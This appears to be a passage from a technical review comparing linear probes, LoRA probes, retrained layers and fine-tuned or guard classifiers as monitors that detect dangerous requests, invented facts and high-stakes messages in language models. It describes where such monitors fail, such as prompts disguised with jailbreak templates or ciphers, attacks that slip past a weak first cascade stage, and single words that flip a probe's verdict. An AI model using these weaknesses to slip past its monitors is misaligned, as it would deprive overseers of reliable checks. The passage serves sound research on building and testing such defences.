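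Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, did use a linear rule. To test whether models can learn as much from simplified text as from ordinary text, they pretrained models of 28 million to 500 million parameters from scratch. They then adapted each one to seven language-understanding tasks in two ways, by training the whole model and by training only a linear head on top. For the largest model pretrained on ordinary text, full fine-tuning averaged 71.2 points and head-only training 60.5, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 57.3. The gap between the two methods didn't shrink as the models grew, measuring 8.9 points at 28 million parameters and 10.7 at 500 million.

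When Velasco and Roque trained all of a network of the same size from random weights, it averaged 62.5, which is better than a trained head on the frozen pretrained model. Most of the seven tasks require judging how two pieces of text relate, for example whether one sentence follows from another. A small model that has only learned to predict the next word may never compute that relation in a form a linear rule can use, and fine-tuning can make it do so.

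However, the ten-point gap probably overstates how much freezing hurts performance. Velasco and Roque tried the same learning rates for both methods, none higher than 0.0001, and made at most five passes over the data. Common optimizers move each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so a thousand steps could move a weight of the head by about 0.1 at most. That is ample for fine-tuning, where millions of weights move together, but may be too little when only the head is trained. Head-only training scored 49.5 on RTE, the sentence-inference task on which Tomihari and Sato saw the head's weights grow fortyfold during probing. Always giving the most common answer would score 53.9, and a well-fitted head should at least match that, since it can ignore the activations. The heads also used activations only from the top of the network, and those from a middle layer might have worked better.

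### LoRA and full fine-tuning with equal care

Alderete and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI-monitoring company Fiddler AI, measured how much of such a gap comes from the learning rate. They trained two 400-million-parameter models to judge whether a user's prompt is safe. Both had been pretrained on the same data, but one reads text in both directions and the other reads from left to right. LoRA adjusted 8.1 million weights, about 2% of the model, and they repeated most configurations with 15 random seeds.

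With conventional learning rates, fixed in advance, full fine-tuning beat LoRA, which trained 2% of the weights, by 2 to 3 percentage points of balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on safe and on unsafe prompts). The researchers then used the same search to choose both methods' learning rates, but only for the model that reads in both directions. For that model, the two methods were equivalent within a margin set before the runs, so the first result alone doesn't show that 2% of the weights is too few to train.

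The form of the training examples had a larger effect. Training LoRA to also write a one-sentence reason after each verdict raised its accuracy by 4.0 points, while a meaningless sentence of the same length did not raise it. The model gives its verdict before the reason, so the reason can't affect the verdict at test time. It must help by changing the weights during training. An ordinary linear probe outputs one number and can't learn from written reasons. Comparing the two methods on bare yes-or-no labels therefore leaves out one potential advantage of fine-tuning.

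Inconsistent labels limit how much a gap of two or three points can mean. Of the 1,964 test prompts, 219 also appeared in the training data, 34 of them with the opposite label. Alderete and colleagues removed the repeated prompts from the test set, but if people label the same prompt differently about 15% of the time, the remaining labels presumably contain many errors too.

Despite high accuracy on familiar data, every trained model wrongly flagged many harmless prompts that look harmful, with rates between 27% and 66%. A prompted classifier with 8 billion parameters flagged only 2 to 3% of them, but it is twenty times larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. The training set may also contribute to the errors, because it repeats thousands of unsafe prompts and so biases the models toward classifying prompts as unsafe.

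### Retraining the top of a Claude model

In their cost study, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic tested methods ranging from a probe to full fine-tuning on one large model from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. The concept was a request for help with biological weapons. Claude 3.5 models wrote about 70,000 training prompts, half dangerous and half harmless, following a list of permitted and restricted content. The researchers then disguised prompts by translating them, putting them into cipher, wrapping them in known jailbreak templates (texts meant to get around a model's safety training), or adding the beginning of an answer for the model to continue.

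Roughly 4,000 of the dangerous test prompts were biology questions from a fixed set, disguised in various ways, some of which were absent from the training data. The other 2,500 came from people Anthropic had asked to attack an earlier safeguard, and each had drawn a harmful response from the model. The harmless part of the test set included OR-Bench, a benchmark with many innocent prompts that look harmful, so false positive rates on it should be higher than on ordinary traffic.

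The table ranks the results by the study's log-scaled AUROC, in which false positive rates from 0.1% to 1% count for half the score. The separate classifiers are smaller models from the same family, trained in full on the same prompts and labeled L to XS by size. Costs are percentages of the cost of running the largest model.

| Classifier | Weights trained on the labels | Added cost | Detection |
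|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, fully fine-tuned | All | 100 | Best |
| Largest model, last layer retrained | One layer | 4.25 | Close to the best, about level with L |
| Separate classifier L | All | 25 | About level with one retrained layer |
| Separate classifier M | All | 9 | Above every probe |
| Probe on an appended question | w and b | 3 | Between M and S |
| Probe with moving average | w and b | 0.1 | Between M and S |
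| Separate classifier S | All | 2 | Below the two better probes |
| Separate classifier XS | All | 0.6 | Above the mean-pooled probe |
| Probe with mean pooling | w and b | 0.1 | Worst |

Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential, so the compute figures for the retrained layer and the two probes that use the least compute are illustrative. Realistic corrections should not change the general pattern, because a single layer is a small part of a large model and a probe is much smaller than a layer. The probe on an appended question uses more compute than classifier S because of the extra tokens, and it is only moderately better. The retrained layer relies on the same appended question. If the question again accounts for 3 points of the compute figure, the layer itself adds only 1.25.

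Retraining one layer thus recovered most of the performance lost by freezing the whole model. Unlike a linear probe, a retrained layer can learn which earlier tokens to draw information about weapons from, and its MLP can combine features in ways that a weighted sum can't, as in the earlier example of "good" and "not good".

The mean-pooled and moving-average probes were trained in the same way, on the average activation of each prompt, and differ only in how they turn token activations into a score at test time. Yet the mean-pooled probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier, while the moving-average probe beat a classifier more than three times that size. A researcher who tested only mean pooling, which is weak on long prompts, would have wrongly attributed the poor result to the frozen weights. The choice of layers also matters. Cunningham and colleagues report in *Constitutional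 Classifiers++* that probes in Anthropic's 2026 system did worse when they read fewer layers.

### Why more layers did not help

Retraining more than the last layer brought no clear benefit. Across three orderings of the training data, the classifiers with two to sixteen retrained layers all performed slightly worse than the fully fine-tuned model, and any improvement from retraining more layers was smaller than the variation between runs.

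This result is consistent with the nesting argument, which concerns only training loss. It suggests that the lower layers already supplied nearly everything the task needed, since retraining deeper layers should have helped more if the model had lacked a feature the task required. In early experiments, Cunningham and colleagues had found that linear probes worked about equally well at every depth up to the last layer, so the relevant information was still available to a retrained layer at that depth.

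The learning rate could have produced a false trend here, much as it did for Alderete and colleagues. The best rate depended strongly on how many layers the researchers trained, so they made the rate inversely proportional to that number. For example, they used ten times the whole-model rate when retraining a tenth of the model. They also used small batches of 32 prompts, which made the results less sensitive to the rate.

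Loss on new prompts from the training distribution was a misleading guide to test performance. Each model saw every training prompt only once, so the last 100 batches served as a validation set. On it, the partly retrained models had much higher losses than fully trained models that did equally well on the test set. Their losses were similar to those of much smaller models that did far worse on the test set. An operator who selected a classifier by validation loss would therefore have rejected partial retraining, even though it worked and takes less compute.

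Cunningham and colleagues suspect that the larger model generalizes better to unfamiliar disguises, an advantage that doesn't show up on prompts from the training distribution. This fits the theory of feature distortion, since most of the pretrained network stays intact. Poor calibration is another possible cause, since badly scaled probabilities raise the loss without changing the ranking that determines the test score. The study doesn't separate these explanations. An operator could test for poor calibration by rescaling each classifier's scores on held-out data before comparing losses.

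### The same classifiers as a first stage

Cunningham and colleagues also placed each classifier at the front of a cascade, with the fully fine-tuned largest model as the second stage. They estimated the cost from harmless prompts alone, since dangerous ones are a negligible share of real traffic:

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

Here f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. If f is 5%, the total is 0.1 + 5 = 5.1% of the largest model's compute with the moving-average probe, and 4.25 + 5 = 9.25% with the retrained layer. The retrained layer ranks prompts better, so it can pass on fewer harmless prompts, but the total can't fall below the 4.25% that the layer itself uses. The moving-average probe was the best first stage for compute budgets below 5%, and the retrained layer generally did better above that. Either one cut compute more than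 tenfold without a significant loss of detection, and both beat small separate classifiers as first stages.

Some cascades scored slightly higher than the largest model alone. The two stages make different mistakes, so a weak first stage with a low threshold can remove harmless prompts that the stronger second stage would have flagged, while missing few dangerous ones.

An attacker would exploit the same arrangement, since a prompt that fools the first stage never reaches the second. No one attacked these classifiers directly, because the people who wrote the 2,500 successful attacks were targeting other models and didn't know about the probes. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model the attacker is manipulating. They add that the small separate classifiers could improve with more training data or with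 distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The order in the table is therefore good evidence of how the classifiers compare on fixed test sets, but weaker evidence about which defence to deploy.

### Linear and LoRA probes for invented facts

Obeso and colleagues compared how well a linear probe and a LoRA probe detect invented names, dates and citations. They asked models for long, detailed answers about science, famous people, court cases and published research. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then marked each name, date or citation as supported or not. Each token in an item was given that item's label.

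Each label covers a whole phrase, but in a phrase such as "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong. Training therefore began with a loss on each token and gradually shifted to a loss on the highest-scoring token in each labelled phrase. This later loss requires only one token in a false phrase to score high, but still requires every token in a true phrase to score low.

The labels are noisy. A human checker agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 items. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia text, the labelling process caught 729 of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unaltered items as errors. Both probes were trained on these labels and tested on labels of the same kind, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than either score alone.

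For each of the two main models, the probes were trained on about 25,000 answers. LongFact and HealthBench contain long answers, and HealthBench's medical questions were not in the probes' training data. TriviaQA has short answers, and MATH tests whether a probe trained to detect invented facts also detects wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The recall columns show recall at a false positive rate of 10%.

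| Test set and model | AUROC, linear | AUROC, LoRA | Recall, linear | Recall, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.854 | 0.894 | 59% | 68% |
| LongFact, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.867 | 0.905 | 65% | 72% |
| HealthBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.856 | 0.896 | 58% | 68% |
| HealthBench, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.873 | 0.906 | 65% | 71% |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.918 | 0.965 | 76% | 91% |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.948 | 0.983 | 86% | 95% |
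| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.845 | 0.885 | 57% | 69% |
| MATH, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.864 | 0.875 | 69% | 65% |

The LoRA probe has the higher AUROC in every row, usually by 0.03 to 0.05. Three other models, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, showed gains of 0.04 to 0.06 on LongFact after training on only 2,000 answers each. On long answers from the 70-billion-parameter model, the LoRA probe missed 28% of the invented items, compared with 35% for the linear probe. The improvement is worthwhile, but Obeso and colleagues consider neither probe reliable enough for practical use.

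The exception is the last row, mathematics, where the LoRA probe has a slightly higher AUROC but catches fewer wrong solutions at the 10% threshold, 65% against 69%. The two ROC curves must therefore cross, with the LoRA probe ahead at looser thresholds. Feature distortion could produce this result, because training on invented names might damage features that respond to faulty reasoning. But on the smaller Llama model the LoRA probe gained 12 points of recall on the same test, and on the unfamiliar medical questions its lead was about as large as on LongFact. A reversal in one model on one test set is not enough to establish that LoRA probes generalize worse.

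### The same adapters with a yes-or-no answer

Obeso and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters to give the label in words. They showed the model one sentence from an answer it had written, asked whether the sentence contained a hallucination, and trained it to reply "Yes" or "No". Without any training, this self-evaluation reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 on short answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long ones. LoRA training improved those results only slightly, so on long answers the fine-tuned model still did far worse than even a linear probe usually does. The tasks differ somewhat, because the fine-tuned model judges whole sentences and the probe judges single items.

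Alderete and colleagues found almost no difference between a classification head and a generated verdict, so asking for a word can't be the whole explanation, but timing may be. A probe reads the activations as the model writes a doubtful date, whereas the yes-or-no classifier has to reconstruct the problem later from a question about a whole sentence. The classifier also learns from one label per sentence, which doesn't show where the error is. Obeso and colleagues optimized the question before training rather than during it, and acknowledge that a better design might do better. Their result shows that two classifiers that both train LoRA adapters on the same model can differ more from each other than a linear probe differs from a LoRA probe.

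### Detectors that read another model's text

A LoRA probe could learn signs of uncertainty specific to the model it is trained on. To test this, Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe on each of their five models and had it check answers written by the other four. AUROC typically stayed within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the model's own answers. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B also did about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers as when trained on Mistral's own.

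Another model must therefore be able to recover most of what these probes detect from the finished text. Probes on larger models did better on every model's answers, perhaps because larger models encode more facts to check the answers against. The comparison doesn't prove this, since the same LoRA settings give a larger model more trainable weights.

### Two cases without a clear gain

In an informal report on an online forum, a researcher said that a quick attempt to train a classifier with LoRA had done worse than linear probing. The researcher had been comparing linear probes that detect harmful content with circuit breakers, a defence that uses LoRA to disrupt a model's internal computation when it produces such content. They suspected that the LoRA classifier had overfitted, because even a lightly constrained probe could fit the training set very easily and extra trainable weights could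 only make this worse. They gave no figures and conceded that a more careful search for settings might have changed the outcome. In the same experiments, the LoRA-based defence beat the linear probes, so training more weights was not harmful in general.

*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a mixed result on a different task, identifying a behaviour trained into a model. The study compares LoRA-trained adapters with a probe that compresses the activations to 512 numbers and passes them through a small neural network. In three tests on unfamiliar cases, the standard adapters averaged 51.9, 49.4 and 35.3 points. An improved version, which goes layer by layer through the changes left by fine-tuning, averaged 52.1, 52.3 and 41.3. The probe beat both versions in the second test but lost to the improved one in the first and third. Unlike the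 probe, the adapters can also describe the behaviour in words.

### Changing the deployed model or paying for a second pass

Unlike a linear probe, a LoRA probe changes what the monitored model writes. Obeso and colleagues measured the damage on Llama-3.1-8B and varied the weight λ of the penalty that limits it:

total loss = (1 − λ) × probe loss + λ × penalty

The penalty is either the next-token loss or the KL divergence between the changed model and the original, which measures how far the probabilities of the next token have moved:

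KL = Σ p_changed × log(p_changed / p_original)

The divergence is summed over all possible next tokens at each position, then averaged over the positions in the text. If the original model gives two candidate words probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the changed model gives them 48% and 52%, the divergence is 0.105. If the changed model instead gives them 65.5% and 34.5%, the divergence is about 0.005.

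The win rate in the next table is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the changed model's answers to the original's, so 50% means no difference. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Detector on Llama-3.1-8B | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUROC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, next-token penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
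| LoRA, next-token penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

Most of the main experiments used the next-token penalty at 0.01, so the LoRA probe's best-known scores come from a setting that, on this model, made the chatbot noticeably worse. The KL penalty at 0.5 removes nearly all of the measured damage and keeps 0.036 of the 0.040 gain over the linear probe, or about 90%. Its win rate of 52.8% has a margin of error of about two points, so it is weak evidence that the answers improved. Obeso and colleagues recommend this kind of penalty because the next-token penalty had erratic effects, and raising its weight sometimes increased the divergence.

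Averages like these could miss changes in particular kinds of answer. With a weak penalty, Obeso and colleagues noticed that their models became more cautious, but only when the probe was on the last layer. One model still named the wrong referee for a match but added that it couldn't confirm the name, and another said it couldn't find the studies it had just cited. These examples are anecdotal. A user might welcome both changes, but the researchers were training a detector and didn't intend either.

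Another experiment used the detector to make the model abstain, replacing its answer with "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed 0.5. On a set of difficult factual questions, this cut Llama-3.3-70B's wrong answers from about 55 per hundred questions to 9, but it also cut the correct ones from 21 to 10. The KL penalty was set to 0.5, so the model's ordinary behaviour should have stayed close to the original.

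Cunningham and colleagues decided against training the deployed model to classify. They cite the risk of side effects, a detector that is harder to update, and further complication of an already complex training process. An operator who shares these concerns can run the changed layers as a side branch, but then pays twice from the first changed layer on:

extra share of the computation = number of layers from the first changed one to the detector / total number of layers

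In Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues' LoRA probe reads layer 76 of 80 and changes every layer from the first onwards, so a separate run takes 95% of the compute of a full pass, or about 133 billion operations per token. With adapters only in layers 61 to 76, it would take 20%, or 28 billion, which is still more than the 16 billion for a separate 8-billion-parameter classifier. Running only a retrained last layer would take under 2 billion, plus the operations for any appended question. Cunningham and colleagues found that retraining one layer worked almost as well as retraining many, so adapters in only the last few layers before the probe may be enough, though detecting invented facts may require changes deeper in the network than detecting dangerous requests does.

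## Experiments that set a probe on a large model against smaller fine-tuned classifiers

To monitor a 70-billion-parameter chatbot, an operator would realistically choose between a probe on the chatbot's activations and a much smaller fine-tuned model run alongside it. The operator is unlikely to fine-tune a second model of the chatbot's size just for monitoring.

The difference in accuracy between these two options mixes two effects:

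probe on large model − fine-tuned small model = gain from size − loss from freezing

The gain from size is how much better a probe does on the large model than on the small one. The loss from freezing the weights is how much better the small model does when fine-tuned than when probed. If the large-model probe and the fine-tuned small model score the same, both effects could be zero or both could be large. Probing the small model as well would make it possible to measure each effect, but few studies do this.

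### Training and test data for high-stakes messages

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes and their fine-tuned classifiers on the same roughly 8,000 messages written by GPT-4o. When they asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the messages relied too much on telltale words. So they had it first invent pairs of situations that shared a topic and the same kinds of people. In one pair, a teacher's class finds that illegal chemical waste is killing fish, while another teacher's class is losing interest in composting. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, varying the tone, length, format and language (English, French, German or Hindi).

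GPT-4o also rated the stakes of every message from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped messages rated 4 to 7 and those where GPT-4o was unsure. To find misleading words, they used a classifier that only counts words. It labelled 88.9% of the training data correctly, so vocabulary alone strongly predicted the label.

The test data came from six existing collections:

- conversations that include harmful requests (Anthropic HH-RLHF)
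- dialogues with an assistant that uses software tools (ToolACE)
- medical reports (MT Samples)
- conversations between doctors and patients (MTS Dialog)
- social media posts about mental health (Mental Health)
- prompts written to provoke harmful behaviour (Aya Redteaming)

These texts differ a lot from the training messages. The training messages average 99 tokens, while the averages for the test collections range from 23 (Aya Redteaming) to 804 (ToolACE). Neither the probes nor the fine-tuned classifiers had trained on any of this material, so the shift was the same for both.

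GPT-4o labelled the test data too, and the researchers again removed the ambiguous cases. Real traffic includes such cases, so every classifier would probably score lower on it. On a small sample, human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's labels 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time. On Aya Redteaming, where many prompts depend on cultural background, those figures fell to 75% and 58%.

### A tie with the medium-sized models

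McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B and tried six pooling rules. Attention weighting did best on development data, two kinds of averaging came close, and using the last token alone did consistently badly. For comparison, they fine-tuned all the weights of four smaller models: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They could not fine-tune anything larger because of technical limitations.

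They also prompted those four models, along with Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B itself. To avoid refusals, they compared the probabilities each model assigned to two given replies, one calling the conversation high-stakes and one calling it low-stakes, instead of letting it answer freely.

| Classifier | Trained on the labels | Mean AUROC on the six test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | Nothing | 0.929 |
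| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | All weights | Above the 70B probe |
| Probe on Llama-3.3-70B | Probe only | 0.916 |
| Probe on Gemma-3-27B | Probe only | 0.913 |
| Gemma-3-12B, fine-tuned | All weights | Below the 70B probe |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | Probe only | 0.887 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | Nothing | 0.877 |
| Models with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned or prompted | All weights or nothing | Below the 8B probe |

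The scores of the prompted models are uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, McKenzie and colleagues give 0.970 for prompted Llama-3.3-70B and 0.916 for prompted Llama-3.1-8B, again as averages over the six test sets. The largest prompted model scores higher than the probe with either set of scores, but the 8B model could score lower than the probe or the same.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best of the other classifiers caught 55%. Prompted Llama-3.1-8B was among the classifiers that beat the probe at this rate, even though its AUROC was lower. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the alternatives could work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

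On this concept, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.887 and the probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.916, a gain of 0.029. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model gave a slightly higher score than the larger model's probe, so it must have improved on probing the same model by more than 0.029. Most of the gain from size had already appeared at 27 billion parameters, which suggests that probing an even larger model might not close the gap.

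This estimate is rough. The researchers tested only every fifth layer of the smaller models, so the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B may score slightly above 0.887. Llama-3.3-70B also comes from a later release, so it may differ from Llama-3.1-8B in more than size.

Results differ widely across the six collections, which the averages do not show. On Aya Redteaming, the probes beat every other classifier except prompted Llama-3.3-70B. On the mental health posts, they did worse than nearly every other classifier, partly because they flagged short remarks with no context, such as a question about a schedule. On ToolACE, they missed many cases that are high-stakes only because of how the assistant is deployed. For example, quoting a stock price is routine in most conversations but can be high-stakes for an assistant that supplies real-time trading data.

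### How much depends on the training run

The fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter model, Gemma-3-12B, did worse than the 8-billion-parameter one, probably not because of its size. The fine-tuned models' results varied substantially between random seeds, and McKenzie and colleagues suspect that they didn't search enough settings for Gemma-3-12B. Its results were very sensitive to the number of small batches that training combines before each weight update. Combining 4 batches gave an AUROC of about 0.9 on ToolACE's development data, while combining 128 gave less than 0.7.

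Each method's average comes from only three runs, so an operator who fine-tunes a single model could get one that scores well above or below the probe. The operator might not be able to tell which from high accuracy on synthetic validation data, since even the probe scored above 0.99 on synthetic test messages but only 0.916 on the external collections.

The probe's savings in this study came mainly from running the classifier, not training it. Training a probe took up to two hours on a single A100 GPU, even with the activations already computed, while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B took about two hours on a faster H100.

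### Adding examples from the deployment

Four of the six collections had development data separate from the test data. McKenzie and colleagues trained the probes, which had already been trained on the synthetic messages, for another 20 passes on a few of these examples, half of them high-stakes. As few as 32 examples improved the average AUROC. With more examples, the probes outperformed prompted Llama-3.3-70B, which had beaten them before this extra training.

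Training first on the synthetic messages and then on deployment examples produced better probes than training on deployment examples alone, even when there were 256 of them. The advantage shrank as the number of deployment examples grew. Training once on a mixture of both worked slightly worse than training in two stages.

However, the researchers did not give the fine-tuned models the same extra examples, which they list as a limitation. The theory of feature distortion suggests that fine-tuned models could gain at least as much, since the extra examples cover part of the shift. For prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers used the examples only to choose among four prompt templates. The result shows that a probe can adapt quickly to a new setting, but not that it adapts better than the fine-tuned or prompted models.

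### Errors caused by single words

About 100 hand-written prompts exposed weaknesses that the averages don't show. In one, a user asked whether it was wrong to have gone through the emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery. The probe called this high-stakes, but when McKenzie and colleagues removed the word "emergency", it called the message low-stakes. The probe also missed a call for "responsible money laundering" written in ethical-sounding language. Humour sometimes lowered the score of a dangerous request, as did combining it with an innocent one, such as a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary followed by instructions for harassing people.

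Some of these errors come from the pooling rule. In a request about a signal jammer, the token "jammer" got a high score, which shows that the frozen activations contained evidence of harm, but the probe's attention weights favoured the harmless words "research" and "purposes".

The training data probably contributed to the errors too. In that data, "emergency" was among the words that best predicted a high-stakes label, and "minor" was among the best predictors of a low-stakes one. A fine-tuned classifier could learn to rely on the same words, and the researchers tested these prompts only on the probe, so the errors can't be attributed to freezing the weights. The probe did learn more than vocabulary, since a classifier that only counts words did far worse on the six test collections.

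### Guard models that learned other labels

Other studies compare probes with guard models, which are classifiers that developers fine-tune to flag harmful text and release for general use. Researchers don't have to fine-tune anything themselves, but the probe and the guard model have different training data.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, trained probes on layer 40 of Gemma-3-27B, using the average activation of each prompt. Besides a linear probe, they tested a polynomial one:

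score = b + w·h + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ × (uₖᵣ·h)ᵏ, with k from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64

The first two terms are the linear probe. Each later term projects the activation h onto 64 trained directions u, raises the results to the power k, and sums them with trained weights λ. This lets the probe use products of coordinates. In the earlier example of "good" and "not good", the label depended on the product of x₁ and x₂. A second-degree term with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the weights ¼ and −¼ gives ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)² = x₁x₂, which separates the phrases perfectly. The full polynomial has 1.38 million trainable values, compared with 5,377 for the linear probe.

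Training adds the terms one degree at a time and leaves the earlier ones fixed, so an operator can stop after any degree and still have a working classifier. The operator can skip the higher terms for a prompt that the linear part already scores confidently.

The concept was harmful prompts, as labelled in WildGuardMix, a dataset with about 87,000 training examples and 1,700 test examples. The linear probe had an F1 score of 86.9 out of 100, and the polynomial probe scored 88.5. Llama Guard 3, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, scored 76.9, and the smaller ShieldGemma scored 69.9 with the best possible threshold. GPT-4o mini scored 86.6 with little effort put into its prompt.

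Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that the probes were trained on WildGuardMix, while the guards and prompted models were not tuned to it. The test data came from the same dataset, so they differed in distribution from what the guards were trained on. A linear probe on layer 32 scored 97.8 on held-out training data but 88.0 on the test set, so the test portion is evidently harder or has noisier labels.

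The probes also scored lower when tested on a different dataset. Oldfield and colleagues trained classifiers on WildGuardMix and tested them on ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, about 7% of which are labeled toxic. The linear probe caught 79% of the toxic prompts, but only 33% of the prompts it flagged were toxic, which gives an F1 of 46.3. The polynomial probe reached an F1 of 57.7. Part of the drop comes from differences in what the two datasets define as harmful. For example, a request for bikini wallpapers is labeled harmless in ToxicChat, but the polynomial probe flagged it as harmful. A guard model tested on WildGuardMix may score lower for the same reason, without being worse at detecting harmful prompts.

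### Reading every layer and every token

Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, include two comparisons that come closer to equal training data. Their probes don't commit to one layer. They first summarize the tokens in each layer as one vector, then combine the layers' vectors into a single vector for a linear classifier. The simplest version takes an average or a maximum at both steps. A second version computes weights from trained vectors:

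weight of item i = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ), where sᵢ = tanh(w·xᵢ)

Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, no token can get more than e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another. If 10 tokens out of 1,000 are dangerous, they can make up at most 7% of the summary. The third version uses self-attention, as transformer layers do, and has no such limit. It has 35 million trainable parameters, over four times as many as the LoRA adapters of Alderete and colleagues, but it leaves the monitored model unchanged.

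The monitored model, Llama-3.2-3B, is smaller than most of the guards it was compared with. On WildGuardMix, averaging or taking the maximum scored 82.8, the trained weights 86.0 and self-attention 88.6. Meyoyan and Del Corro also list WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard that Oldfield and colleagues had left out. The same researchers built WildGuard and WildGuardMix, so the guard's definition of harm should match the test labels.

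| Classifier | Built on | Relation to WildGuardMix | F1 on its test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 7B model | Same makers | 88.9 |
| Self-attention probe | Llama-3.2-3B | Trained on it | 88.6 |
| Polynomial probe | Gemma-3-27B | Trained on it | 88.5 |
| Linear probe | Gemma-3-27B | Trained on it | 86.9 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | Undisclosed size | Not tuned to it | 86.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B model | Not tuned to it | 76.9 |
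| ShieldGemma | 2B model | Not tuned to it | 69.9 |

With about 1,700 test prompts, the top three differ by only a handful of prompts. The probes beat Llama Guard 3 by 10 points or more, but they have no lead over a guard whose makers used the same labelling rules.

Meyoyan and Del Corro took the probes trained on WildGuardMix and tested them on ToxicChat, which differs from the training data of both the probes and WildGuard. The self-attention probe scored 72.9 and WildGuard 70.8. The simple pooling probe fell to 53.3, so here the design of the probe mattered more than whether the classifier was a probe or a fine-tuned model. The other guards scored between 47.1 and 70.0, but they had been trained on various other data, and Meyoyan and Del Corro treat these comparisons as indicative only.

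In the unshifted version of the test, the probes trained on ToxicChat. The self-attention probe scored 84.5, compared with 82.2 for ToxicChat-T5-large, a 780-million-parameter classifier from the dataset's makers. The probed model was about four times the size of that classifier, so the probe again had the advantage of a larger model. On two much larger models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same kind of probe scored 86.2 and 83.8. Both models use only about 3 billion parameters per token, so these results don't test whether a model that does more computation per token would improve the score.

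The most accurate probe, which uses self-attention, noticeably increased the time needed to process a prompt and produce one token, from 26 milliseconds without a probe to 40. Running WildGuard first and then the chatbot took 100 milliseconds. The probe with trained weights took only 31 milliseconds but scored 2.6 points lower on WildGuardMix.

### When even a small old model beats the guards

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, report that linear probes beat guard models on almost everything they tested. To choose a layer, they find the direction in each one that best separates the two classes:

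direction ∝ S⁻¹ × (average unsafe activation − average safe activation)

S measures how much activations vary within each class, so the formula favours directions along which the class averages are far apart and each class varies little. They score each layer's direction by AUROC on 100 validation prompts, choose the best layer, and train a logistic regression or similar linear classifier at that layer.

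The probes were trained on 500 labelled prompts from each test domain. The guards were used off the shelf, without those labels, so only the guards faced a distribution shift. Many of the labels follow written policies on subjects such as financial regulation and data protection, which a general guard may not cover. ShieldGemma's F1 was zero in four of the twelve policy domains, so it caught essentially none of the unsafe prompts there.

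| Test set | Probe on Llama-3.2-3B | Probe on BERT-base | Best guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.990 | 0.955 | 0.875 |
| EU AI Act | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.633 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.957 | 0.848 | 0.879 |
| Social media messages | 0.794 | 0.716 | 0.699 |
| Prompt injection | 0.874 | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Implicit hate speech | 0.744 | 0.688 | 0.668 |

BERT-base dates from 2018 and has about 110 million parameters, yet probes on it beat every guard on 13 of the 14 test sets, including guards with 5 and 8 billion parameters. The 500 labels from the right domain are a more plausible explanation for these results than BERT representing danger better than a model some seventy times its size. A guard fine-tuned on the same 500 labels might catch up.

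Some of the test sets may also be easy to classify by vocabulary. On education prompts, a linear probe on BERT's word embeddings, before any layer had processed them in context, had an AUROC of 0.97, so a probe hardly needs a large model's computation to succeed there. Such easy test sets also make the study weaker evidence about how to choose a layer. The chosen layer always came within 0.015 AUROC of the best one, but on education prompts every layer of Llama-3.2-3B from the sixth on scored between 0.97 and 0.99, so almost any choice would have worked.

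### What a matched comparison would hold equal

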